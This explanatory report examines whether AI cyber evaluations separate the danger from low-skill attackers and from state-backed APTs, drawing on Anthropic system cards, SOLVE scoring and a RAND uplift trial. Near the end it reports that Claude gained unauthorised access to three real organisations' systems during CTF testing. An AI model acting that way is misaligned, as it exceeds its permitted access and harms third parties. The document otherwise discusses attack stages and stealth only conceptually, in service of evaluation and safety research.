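# Do AI cyber evaluations measure the danger from low-skill attackers and from advanced persistent threats separately?

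## Two kinds of attacker, and what holds each of them back

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can break into computer systems or help a person do so. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. In a typical test, the model receives a goal and access to a prepared system, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which their own rules require stronger safeguards.

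A cyber evaluation score describes only the model, but the danger also depends on who uses the model and against what target. A petty criminal who has never written attack code needs different help than an intelligence service with a large technical staff does. A test can cover the help the criminal needs but omit the help the service needs.

### The range of attackers

A low-skill attacker is a person or small group that cannot build or adapt attack tools without help. Most are criminals who look for poorly defended targets. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced group, usually working for a state, that breaks into chosen networks and stays there unnoticed for a long time.

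These two kinds of attacker are the ends of a range. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, divided that range into three groups. It put highly capable states at the top. The middle group was other capable states, companies that sell intrusion services to states, and organised crime. Novices were at the bottom, among them opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who attack systems for a political cause. The NCSC expected established criminal groups, which are in the middle group, to build tools with AI and sell them to anyone willing to pay, so a low-skill attacker may benefit from a model without using one.

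The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, compared its members' published safety thresholds and found that they focus on help for people with little expertise and generally do not discuss APTs, although the Forum acknowledges that APTs may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is an exception, since its highest risk level includes help for expert, well-resourced actors against hardened targets, meaning systems that are up to date, carefully configured and protected by several layers of defence. Anthropic is another. When it tested Claude 4, it wrote one threat model (an account of who might attack, what they want, what they can already do and where a model would help) for low-skill attackers and another for APTs. The general lack of attention to APTs is a significant gap if Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, is right that hostile states are behind 75% of cyber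 attacks on the UK's national infrastructure, a figure reported in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

### The steps of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages, where failure at any one can stop the attacker. The best-known version, published by the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this version to look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for an attacker to get through. A model that helps only with the other stages changes little. Lockheed Martin's list places keeping access mainly in the fifth stage, installation, and has no separate stage for staying undetected. Both need separate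 treatment here because the two kinds of attacker depend on them to very different degrees.

The attacker begins by choosing a target. Low-skill attackers will take any network with a weakness they can use, and they move on if one search fails. An APT targets a particular ministry or power company and must learn how that network works. This takes a lot of work, but the state behind the APT has the staff and time to do it.

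An attacker next needs tools, which include malicious software and exploits, meaning working code or input that uses a software flaw to gain control over a system. Tools are the bottleneck for low-skill attackers, who can download or buy them but cannot work out why one fails on a particular machine or modify it. An APT employs professional tool developers.

Getting into a weak target may then be quite easy. Many owners are slow to install fixes for known flaws, and staff reuse passwords or open malicious emails. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reported that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began through applications open to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. These familiar routes mostly fail against a hardened target, so the attacker may need a zero-day,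 a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. Finding one can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, and a zero-day loses much of its value once the maker learns of it and issues a fix. An APT is therefore limited partly by its supply of zero-days.

Once inside the network, the attacker has to move from the first machine to the ones that matter, gathering passwords and permissions on the way. On a small, badly run network, this takes few steps. On a large one, a novice would probably get lost. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give novices no uplift in this step. An APT knows how to do it, but has difficulty doing it without being detected.

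Stealth means acting without alerting security software or human defenders, and persistence means keeping access for weeks or months despite clean-ups and changed passwords. A criminal who encrypts a company's files for ransom deliberately reveals the attack when demanding payment, and needs to stay hidden only until then. A spy who is discovered can lose the access, the tools and perhaps the zero-day used to get in. The risk of detection and the work of keeping access are therefore further bottlenecks for an APT, but they hardly affect a low-skill attacker.

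The attacker's last step is to reach the goal, which may be theft, extortion or destruction. The NCSC expected AI to help all three of its attacker groups at this step, because a model can sort through stolen data quickly.

An attacker's bottleneck also depends on the target. Even state-linked intrusions often used flaws for which a fix was already available, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the same annual review. An APT does not need zero-days against a target that has not installed such fixes. The scheme is also a judgement based on how the two groups work, and nobody has measured it in full. Rodriguez and colleagues had expert interviews and incident records from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, but they still call estimating the cost of each stage subjective and dependent on context.

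### Three forms of uplift

Uplift is the gain in success, speed or scale that an AI model gives an attacker, compared with the same attacker without it. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which covers speed and scale. Since speed and scale can matter to different people, counting three forms is clearer: doing what was previously impossible, working faster, and operating at a larger scale.

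Whether AI gives attackers a new ability depends on what they could already do. A novice who gets a first working tool has gained a new ability, even if the technique is twenty years old. An APT gains one only if the model does something the group's own specialists could not, such as finding a flaw in a system they had failed to break into. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged it highly likely that AI would improve the discovery of zero-days for skilled actors able to adapt or build their own models. For novices, it predicted uplift "from a low base" in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

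Speed matters most when attackers and defenders are racing each other. By May 2025 the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in attacks had shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. A large enough speedup can also give attackers a new ability, for example by cutting a search from an impractical ten years to a month.

The NCSC currently sees AI's main effect in the scale of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, Horne argued at the launch of the annual review in November 2026 that AI has not invented new ways to attack, and that the danger lies in attackers finding and using long-neglected weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale. techUK adds that none of the AI use the centre saw in real attacks had produced a new class of attack. This finding about techniques does not rule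 out that many novices did things they could not do before, and a large number of slightly better novices may be a serious problem in itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an unresolved question how developers should weigh such cumulative uplift against a gain that lets one actor carry out one very large attack.

### The kinds of test

The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and proves it by recovering a hidden string. Testers often grade CTFs by difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished ones, which ranged from trivial tasks, through easy ones that a practitioner with limited experience can solve, to hard ones that challenge experienced people. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. CTFs are easy to repeat and mark, but the solver knows that a flag exists and what to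 look for, which a real intruder does not. If solutions are on the internet, the model may have seen them in training. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers equip their models with different tools for these tests, which makes scores hard to compare between companies.

Other tests require the model to find a software flaw, trigger a known one, or write a full exploit. These tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. CyberGym, for example, checks whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software, which is less than taking control of the system. Of the three kinds of test, those on software flaws come closest to the APT's problem of getting in. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that results from tests in which the model can read the program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where an attacker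 cannot see it.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. The model has to explore, remember what it has learned, and use access to one machine to reach the next, so a range can reveal planning failures that a single puzzle would not. Many ranges lack defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum also points out. Success on such a range shows that a model can move through an undefended network, but it is very little evidence of whether the model can avoid detection.

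In all three, the model usually works alone. Uplift is the difference between how people perform with a model and without one. Measuring it directly requires a controlled trial with human participants, which costs much more than testing the model alone.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate why the bottleneck matters so much. Suppose an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, and each step has a fixed chance of success. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the chances for each step.

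| Step (all values invented) | Low-skill attacker, weak target | State operator, hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Entry | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stealth | not needed | 0.3 |
| Persistence | not needed | 0.8 |
| Whole attack | 0.03 | about 0.046 |

The low-skill attacker succeeds 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). If a model raises the chance of a working tool from 0.05 to 0.5, the success rate rises tenfold, to 30% (0.5 × 0.6). The state operator starts at about 4.6% (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8). Perfect tools would raise that by about a twentieth, to 4.8%, while raising the chance of entry from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple it, to nearly 14%.

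Raising a step's probability of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the result by *q*/*p*, so perfecting the step can multiply it by at most 1/*p*. The bottleneck is the step where this limit is highest. For the state operator, the limit is 5 for entry, 3.3 for stealth, 1.25 for persistence and 1.05 for tools. For the low-skill attacker, it is 20 for tools and 1.7 for entry.

Two models could therefore earn the same average score but increase the danger from different attackers. A model that gives anybody a 0.5 chance of getting a working tool doesn't help the operator, who already has a 0.95 chance. A criminal who attacks only weak targets gains nothing from a model that makes it possible to break into hardened ones.

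The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on how the others went, and that changing one chance doesn't change the rest. Real attacks will often violate this assumption. An unknown flaw may let the operator in and also leave fewer traces. If raising entry to 0.6 also raised stealth from 0.3 to 0.4, the attack would succeed about 18% of the time, which is four times the starting value instead of three. A clumsy entry method would leave more traces and lower the chance of stealth.

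The example also covers only one attempt. A criminal who tries a thousand weak targets at 3% can expect 30 successes, and an AI model that only doubled the number of attempts would double the expected number of victims without changing any figure in the table. The operator wants one particular network, and a failed attempt may alert its defenders. Methods that use data on real attacks to estimate the time and money each step takes are meant to improve on invented probabilities.

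### One measure or several

One measure is enough if all these abilities rise with general coding skill, so that a single number predicts them all even when they are not equal. A model's coding skill would then determine its chance of success at every step, and therefore the outcome for both kinds of attacker. Developers could use one scale with a separate warning threshold for each.

The idea has some support. Writing a tool, studying a program for flaws and working through a network all require a model to handle code, plan ahead and recover from mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, found that it made small syntax errors, which did the most damage in long tasks, and tended to get stuck trying minor variations of one approach. A better coder would presumably avoid these faults in every kind of task. Developers' practice also fits the idea to some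 extent, since the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering, among the cyber benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite.

Developers need separate measures if the abilities rise at different speeds. A score based mostly on exploitation puzzles could rise while stealth stayed the same. It could also saturate, with models solving nearly every task, while stealth kept improving. Bengio and colleagues describe progress across the tasks of an attack as uneven, which they attribute partly to the abundance of training data for finding flaws in public code. They also cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school CTF competition but solved nothing in a professional one. That is weaker evidence of uneven progress than it looks, because the same result would occur if all the abilities rose together but were still below a professional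 level.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% in operational security, which includes evading detection, 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting flaws. So the model did best at something an APT needs and a low-skill attacker mostly does not. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the evasion tasks depended less on long runs of exact commands. If so, the gap may reflect the design of the tasks as much as the model's abilities. Results from a single model can show that its abilities differ, but not how fast each is improving. To measure that, testers would have to give the same tasks to successive models and report stealth, persistence and exploitation separately. In 2025 the usual tests often left out evasion and persistence.

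## Claude 4: one set of graded challenges for two kinds of attacker

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its *System Card* (2025), a report on the two models' safety tests, describes separate threat models for low-skill attackers and APTs, then a single set of hacking challenges meant to inform both. These challenges have long been too easy for later models, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The card is still the clearest early case of one test serving two threat models, because Anthropic explained why it included each type of challenge as well as reporting the results.

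### Two threat models and no threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASL). In 2025 the policy had capability thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, but no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any level. Anthropic wrote that cyber capabilities needed ongoing assessment instead, and borrowed the labels "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" for its two cyber threat models. The labels can mislead, because Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards over a different risk. It could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judged that neither Claude 4 model had catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.

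The ASL-3 threat model has two scenarios. In one, a model helps low-level groups carry out known types of very costly attack on poorly hardened targets, or lets elite groups run many more operations in parallel. In the other, unsophisticated attackers carry out far more small attacks. Anthropic estimated that an average attack on a large company does millions or tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that direct costs total $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so even a modest percentage increase would be expensive.

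An "ASL-4" model lets a state with few resources operate like a top-tier APT, or strengthens states that already have such groups. Anthropic thought a model would most likely do this through expert or superhuman skill at finding new vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them.

These threat models do not quite separate low-skill attackers from APTs. An elite group that uses AI to work at a larger scale falls under "ASL-3", while one that scales up "massively" falls under "ASL-4", and Anthropic gave no figure to distinguish the two. The "ASL-4" threat model also focuses on gaining access and does not mention stealth or persistence.

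### How SOLVE grades a challenge

Anthropic graded the challenges with SOLVE, a difficulty score from 0 to 10. Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, developed SOLVE and also carried out the Claude 4 evaluation with Anthropic. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, a judge who knows the solution rates four things from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard a working exploit is to write, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. A "smooth maximum" formula combines these ratings into a score close to the highest of the four, so a challenge that is simple apart from some very difficult mathematics gets a high score.

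| Band | SOLVE score | Who can usually solve it | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0–3.9 | A newcomer to security research | Under 1.5 hours |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | An experienced researcher | 1.5 to 4 hours |
| Hard | 7.0–8.9 | An expert researcher | Much more than 4 hours |
| Expert | 9.0–10.0 | A researcher with top skills | No estimate |

The skill descriptions are Irregular's. The times are Anthropic's, and it calls them very rough.

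Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results for 16 challenges from an Australian competition. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and about 72% of the variation in how long the first team took, both on a logarithmic scale. That is good agreement for a score that doesn't require a competition, though the sample is small and comes from one event.

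Some of the limits that Irregular lists matter a lot for APTs. A judge cannot score the search for a zero-day they do not know about, because the difficulty depends on the flaw. This version of SOLVE also does not cover simulated attacks on networks, yet Anthropic sorted its network challenges into the same bands as the rest. The grades are therefore least well supported for the challenges that Anthropic considered most informative about catastrophic risk. Irregular adds that a single number does not show which skills a challenge requires, and that a challenge may not be equally difficult for people and models.

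### What each band says about each attacker

Anthropic published scores for five categories of challenge. Web challenges involve flaws in web applications, and crypto challenges involve flaws in encryption. In "pwn" challenges, the solver takes control of insecure software on a remote server. In "rev" (reverse engineering) challenges, the solver works out what a compiled program does. In network challenges, the solver explores a network and breaks into several machines on it. Opus 4 solved the following number of challenges in each category.

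| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Crypto | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Pwn | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Rev | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Network | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | none set |
| Total | 23 of 29 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

This adds up to 31 of 58 challenges, or 53%. Irregular's own account of the evaluation, *From Scripts to Strategy*, also gives 31 solved challenges, but out of 48, or 65%. Neither company explains the difference. If the testers never ran ten of the listed challenges, the percentages for some bands are too low.

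The easy challenges are most relevant to low-skill attackers. A newcomer to security research can usually solve them, but somebody who cannot adapt a tool without help often can't. Opus 4 solved every easy web challenge, and Anthropic regards web applications as the largest attack surface for large-scale cybercrime. It also points out that attackers can test web attacks locally and that failure has few consequences. Even a moderate success rate could therefore help novices, who struggle to interpret the output of scanning tools. An APT's staff can already do all this, so for them the easy challenges show at most that the model could take over some routine work.

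A model that reliably solved medium challenges could help either kind of attacker. It would give a novice the skills of an experienced researcher and save an expert a few hours each time. Anthropic likewise expects advanced reverse-engineering ability to make experts more productive or do the entire job for novices. Opus 4 solved neither of the medium reverse-engineering challenges and only a third of all medium challenges, so neither benefit looks dependable.

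The hard challenges should be the most informative about APTs, but they are less informative than the total of 3 solved out of 14 suggests. Opus 4 solved two in cryptography and one in reverse engineering. It failed all four in web and pwn, the categories closest to an APT's task of breaking into a system.

Anthropic uses the pwn challenges mainly to rule danger out. It reasons that a model without these skills is unlikely to help even experts much, because real systems run more complex software, receive frequent updates and resist repeated intrusion attempts. By that reasoning, the failures were reassuring about APTs in May 2025. Successes would have been much weaker evidence of danger, since a real hardened target is more difficult than a puzzle with a planted flaw. The published results also include no challenge in the expert band, although the "ASL-4" threat model is about expert skill.

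For catastrophic risk, Anthropic relied mainly on network challenges. It treated the web, crypto and pwn challenges as signs of lesser harms, such as ransomware, and of narrow elite skills at bottlenecks. But there were only four ordinary network challenges, none of them hard, so each counted for 25 percentage points of the score. Opus 4 solved two, including the first that any Claude model had solved unaided. The network score also did not separately measure whether the model avoided detection, which is the part of this step that APTs find difficult.

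Anthropic also ran Opus 4 on three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each. The model worked through Incalmo, a harness (software that connects a model to its tools) with expert knowledge built in. Anthropic gave no scores for the ranges and reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In an earlier study that Anthropic describes, models using Incalmo completed multistage attacks on nine of ten simulated networks, but no model completed one on any of the networks without it. The range results therefore apply to attackers who have such a harness, which an APT could build but a low-skill attacker would have to get from someone else.

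### Thirty attempts at each challenge

All the scores in the table are pass@30, which means that a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 30 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would therefore get credit for the challenge about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30).

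The measure also hides large improvements. A 20% chance of success per attempt already gives a pass@30 of more than 99%, so raising that chance to 90% would barely change the score. Irregular describes a web challenge with several linked steps that Sonnet 3.7 solved in less than 1% of attempts and Opus 4 in well over half. That difference matters a lot to an attacker who needs to succeed on the first try, but under pass@30, Sonnet 3.7 would still have had up to a 26% chance of full credit.

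An expert can tolerate 19 failures because they can read the model's output, discard what is wrong and test the rest on their own copy of the target's software. In a CTF, finding the hidden string confirms that an attempt worked. A low-skill attacker has no such string and often can't tell a nearly working exploit from a worthless one. Some successes are obvious to anyone, such as a stolen password that opens an account. The expert's advantage is greatest when someone has to work out why an attempt failed and what to change. Anthropic accepted this difference between experts and novices in its rationale for the network challenges. It wrote that high pass@N scores may not directly help novices, who need full autonomy, but that a model able to explore and test hypotheses by itself could be of real use to experts.

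Repeated failures also hurt an attacker's chances more on a monitored network than in a test. Suppose defenders notice one failed attempt in ten (an invented figure) and then shut the attacker out. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within 30 attempts falls from 79% to about 34%. If defenders notice half of the failures, it falls to about 10%.

For an APT, pass@30 is therefore a fair guide to work where failures stay private, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws, but a poor guide to anything the APT does inside the target's network. A criminal who can move on to the next weak target loses less by being noticed, but needs a model that works without expert supervision, which pass@30 does not measure either.

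### What the suite left out

The Claude 4 suite had no separate score for stealth or persistence. A CTF ends when the model recovers the hidden string, so the model doesn't need to keep its access for weeks. Anthropic also reported no penalty for a solution that real defenders would have noticed immediately.

The evaluation did produce some evidence about long operations, though not as a score. Irregular found that Opus 4 adapted to obstacles much better than earlier models, but that small setbacks could still cause a whole attack by either Claude 4 model to fail. In one run, Sonnet 4 tried to save a file in a folder that did not exist. It created the folder, then dropped the plan that had required the file. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short post on the same tests, also lists difficulty keeping to long plans after unexpected obstacles as an important limitation.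 When a model strays from its plan, an expert can correct it, but a novice may not notice. A months-long operation will also involve many more obstacles than a puzzle does.

Tests of stealth existed soon afterwards. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes a suite with three types of challenge, including evasion. In a description of its testing platform, Irregular calls evasion critical to many successful attack campaigns. But Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) breaks down the results of the challenges developed with Irregular only by puzzle category and difficulty. Evasion is not one of the categories, so readers cannot tell how the model did on evasion, one of an APT's main bottlenecks.

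### How other developers describe the attacker

Anthropic had at least written a threat model for APTs. Other developers' thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's survey usually leave them out. Amazon's threshold is about a "moderately skilled actor", roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, who could discover valuable new vulnerabilities with the model's help. Below its highest level, Microsoft refers only to low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors. Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and OpenAI's Critical level refers to hardened targets, but neither specifies the attacker.

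Thresholds based on the target might detect uplift to APTs indirectly, since APTs are the most likely to attack hardened systems. Nearly every company in the survey also treats discovering zero-days, one of an APT's bottlenecks, as a major warning sign. However, a threshold that requires a fully automated attack would not be triggered by a model that does only one difficult step for an expert team.

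The Forum suggests that APTs may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. The claim about value was plausible for a model like Opus 4, which solved about a fifth of the hard challenges, but it is much less plausible for a model that can find zero-days by itself.

The Forum's list includes a cyber threshold for Anthropic, although Anthropic says its policy had none. The entry probably reflects a capability that the policy marked for continued assessment. It is the only entry that refers to stealth, with the phrase "hard-to-detect network intrusions".

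### What became of the two threat models

The Sonnet 4.5 card had three threat models, one more than the Claude 4 card, because Anthropic now separated an increase in very damaging attacks by less sophisticated groups from a large increase in smaller attacks, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The third was uplift to APTs or the creation of new ones. Anthropic thought that a model would have to automate most of a very damaging attack to help less sophisticated groups carry it out, whereas an APT might benefit from a model that did only a small part. This implies that the two groups need different tests, but Anthropic used the same 23 private challenges for all three threat models.

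It improved the scoring by reporting the average success rate of single attempts on these challenges. It also included expert-level challenges, on which Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled operator, a type of attacker not included in any of Anthropic's threat models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, returned to two threat models and to pass@30 but dropped the "ASL" labels. It also explained why the policy had no cyber threshold. The policy defined a catastrophe as a single incident that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. No cyber attack had yet been that large, and Anthropic was very unsure whether one would be. This definition fits neither kind of attacker well. Low-skill criminals cause harm through many small incidents, and an APT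 that spies on a ministry for a year may cause great harm without any single incident meeting the definition.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and stopped using AI Safety Levels to name thresholds. In April it applied the new version to Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners for defensive work. In the model's system card, Anthropic summarises its decisions under the policy for four kinds of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and automated research. The card covers cyber attacks in a separate chapter, not as one of these four risks. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, but says the policy did not require this.

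The policy separates attackers by skill for chemical and biological weapons, with one threshold for help to people with basic technical training and another for help to groups such as expert-backed teams that want to build something new and far more destructive. The cyber chapter instead sorts misuse by activity, from uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, to ones that often are, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It does not distinguish unsophisticated attackers from APTs, although Anthropic had done so in all three of the 2025 cards.

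### The end of graded puzzles as the main measure

Results on Cybench show how quickly the challenges lost their value as a test. Cybench, part of the Claude 4 suite, is a public set of 40 CTFs from four competitions. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced the set, grades each challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran, with 30 attempts per challenge, although Opus 4 solved six more than Sonnet 4 across the five categories of the wider suite. Six months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82% of single attempts. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. These figures come from slightly different subsets, and Anthropic later found that its grading had marked some correct answers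 as wrong, so the true Claude 4 scores may have been higher.

Saturation affects the two threat models differently. Once models solve every easy and medium challenge, a CTF suite has shown most of what it can about low-skill attackers, though not how much of the models' ability such people can use. For APTs, the same suite stops being informative just when measuring the danger from them becomes urgent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

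Anthropic responded by moving towards real software. It reported that Mythos Preview could find zero-days with little human help and turn many of them into working exploits, the ability singled out in the "ASL-4" threat model a year earlier. In 250 trials of one new test, the model had to turn crashes found in an outdated version of the Firefox browser into exploits. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the test showed less variety of skill than the number of trials might suggest. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. The target also lacked much of the browser's hardening, including the sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over part of the program, and other layers of defence.

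Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was considering whether to keep reporting CTFs, and its June summary of the cyber results for Claude Mythos 5 cited exploit development as its example of the skills tested. But that summer Anthropic still described CTFs as one of the ways it assesses cyber capabilities, when it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such challenges. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, it did have access. The incidents show that skill at CTFs can carry over to real systems.

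Irregular changed its methods too. Its *FrontierCyber* presents tests on real systems, and these tests have found previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the old scale from single puzzles to whole operations. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds reconnaissance, social engineering, planning, and operational security, which includes evasion. Persistence is not one of these six capabilities, though a step can aim for it. A judge scores each step of an operation for every capability except planning, which gets one score for the whole operation.

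This is much closer to what a comparison of the two attackers needs, provided that testers publish the separate scores. The combined score still hides stealth. For a single step, it is ln(Σe^*c* − 4), where *c* is the score for each of five capabilities. In Irregular's example, a step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, so the need for stealth adds only 0.2. In the invented example of the state operator, by contrast, a 30% chance of staying unnoticed cut the operator's chance of success by 70%.

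Irregular also scored a published imitation of operations by APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The whole operation scored 5.4, in the medium band, which suggests that technical difficulty explains only part of what sets such a group apart. But the imitation consists of publicly reported methods, so the score does not mean that an experienced researcher could do what APT29 does against an alert ministry.

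Irregular also proposes using SOLVE+ to estimate uplift. The estimate is the gap between what an operator can do unaided and the hardest step the model can complete, so a model that completes an expert-level step would give any user expert-level ability. By this measure, novices always gain the most because they start with the least ability. This assumes that novices can get from the model everything the model achieves alone in a test, and only an experiment with people can show whether they can.

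## The RAND trial: what people of different skill gain from AI

A human uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. Randomly assigning participants to the two groups should make the groups otherwise similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a randomised trial of hacking from RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported in May, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, that they had found little reliable evidence that AI helped people complete an attack. Four weeks later, RAND reported that newer AI agents had solved all the trial's challenges almost unaided.

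### How the trial worked

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. RAND gave half of them access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it. It compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, but did not study expert hackers. RAND wanted to know how the risk from AI is spread across attackers, and thought the gap in knowledge was largest for people below expert level.

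Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the first steps to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND classes the chains as CTFs, but they resemble real attacks more than a single puzzle does because participants had to link several steps. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

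The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots. In a chat, the person describes the problem, reads the advice, tries it on the target and reports what happened. Each step therefore depends on whether the person can ask a useful question and recognise a wrong answer.

### Small differences in a small trial

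RAND describes its uplift estimates for completing a whole chain as generally not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of that size. Nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI, so we can't tell from those completion rates whether AI gave no help or some help but not enough.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but the speed differences were not statistically significant either. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that novices gain more "limited".

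A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from small groups can be. Suppose the participants formed four equal groups of about 39, so that novices and technical participants each had one group with AI and one without. Suppose also that 20% of novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. The 18-point difference is RAND's, but the other numbers are invented. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.20 × 0.80/39 + 0.38 × 0.62/39), or about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 38 points, so the data would be consistent with both no uplift and a near tripling of the completion rate.

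The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of all four groups. If technical participants went from 40% to 45%, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have an interval from roughly −16 to 42 points. A trial would need more than 1,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. RAND's results are therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices more, and not good evidence that AI doesn't help.

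The speed figures also cover only the people who finished, a problem that a larger trial would not remove. Those who finish without AI are probably the most able novices, whereas with AI some weaker ones finish too, and they may be slow. The two groups would then differ in skill, and 2.2 could understate how much faster AI would make the same person.

Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured what people gain from a model with its safeguards in place, which is the right measure for a criminal with an ordinary chatbot account. The result may understate the gain for someone using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Safeguards seem to matter outside trials as well. The University of Edinburgh's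 *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes research in which they significantly reduced harm from the major chatbots.

### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. "Execution" uplift would instead improve their performance throughout the chain.

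AI can raise the completion rate by the same amount whether it helps with one question or with all of them. Suppose a chain has five questions, and a novice has a 35% chance of passing the first and a 70% chance of passing each of the other four. The novice's chance of finishing is about 8% (0.35 × 0.7⁴). If AI doubles the chance of passing the first question and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing rises to about 17%. Multiplying the chance of passing each question by about 1.15 would have the same effect.

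On a harder chain, where the chance of passing each later question is 20% instead of 70%, doubling the chance of passing the first question raises the completion rate from about 0.06% to 0.11%. More people would start the attack, but almost none would finish it. This fits what RAND saw, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest uplift in execution.

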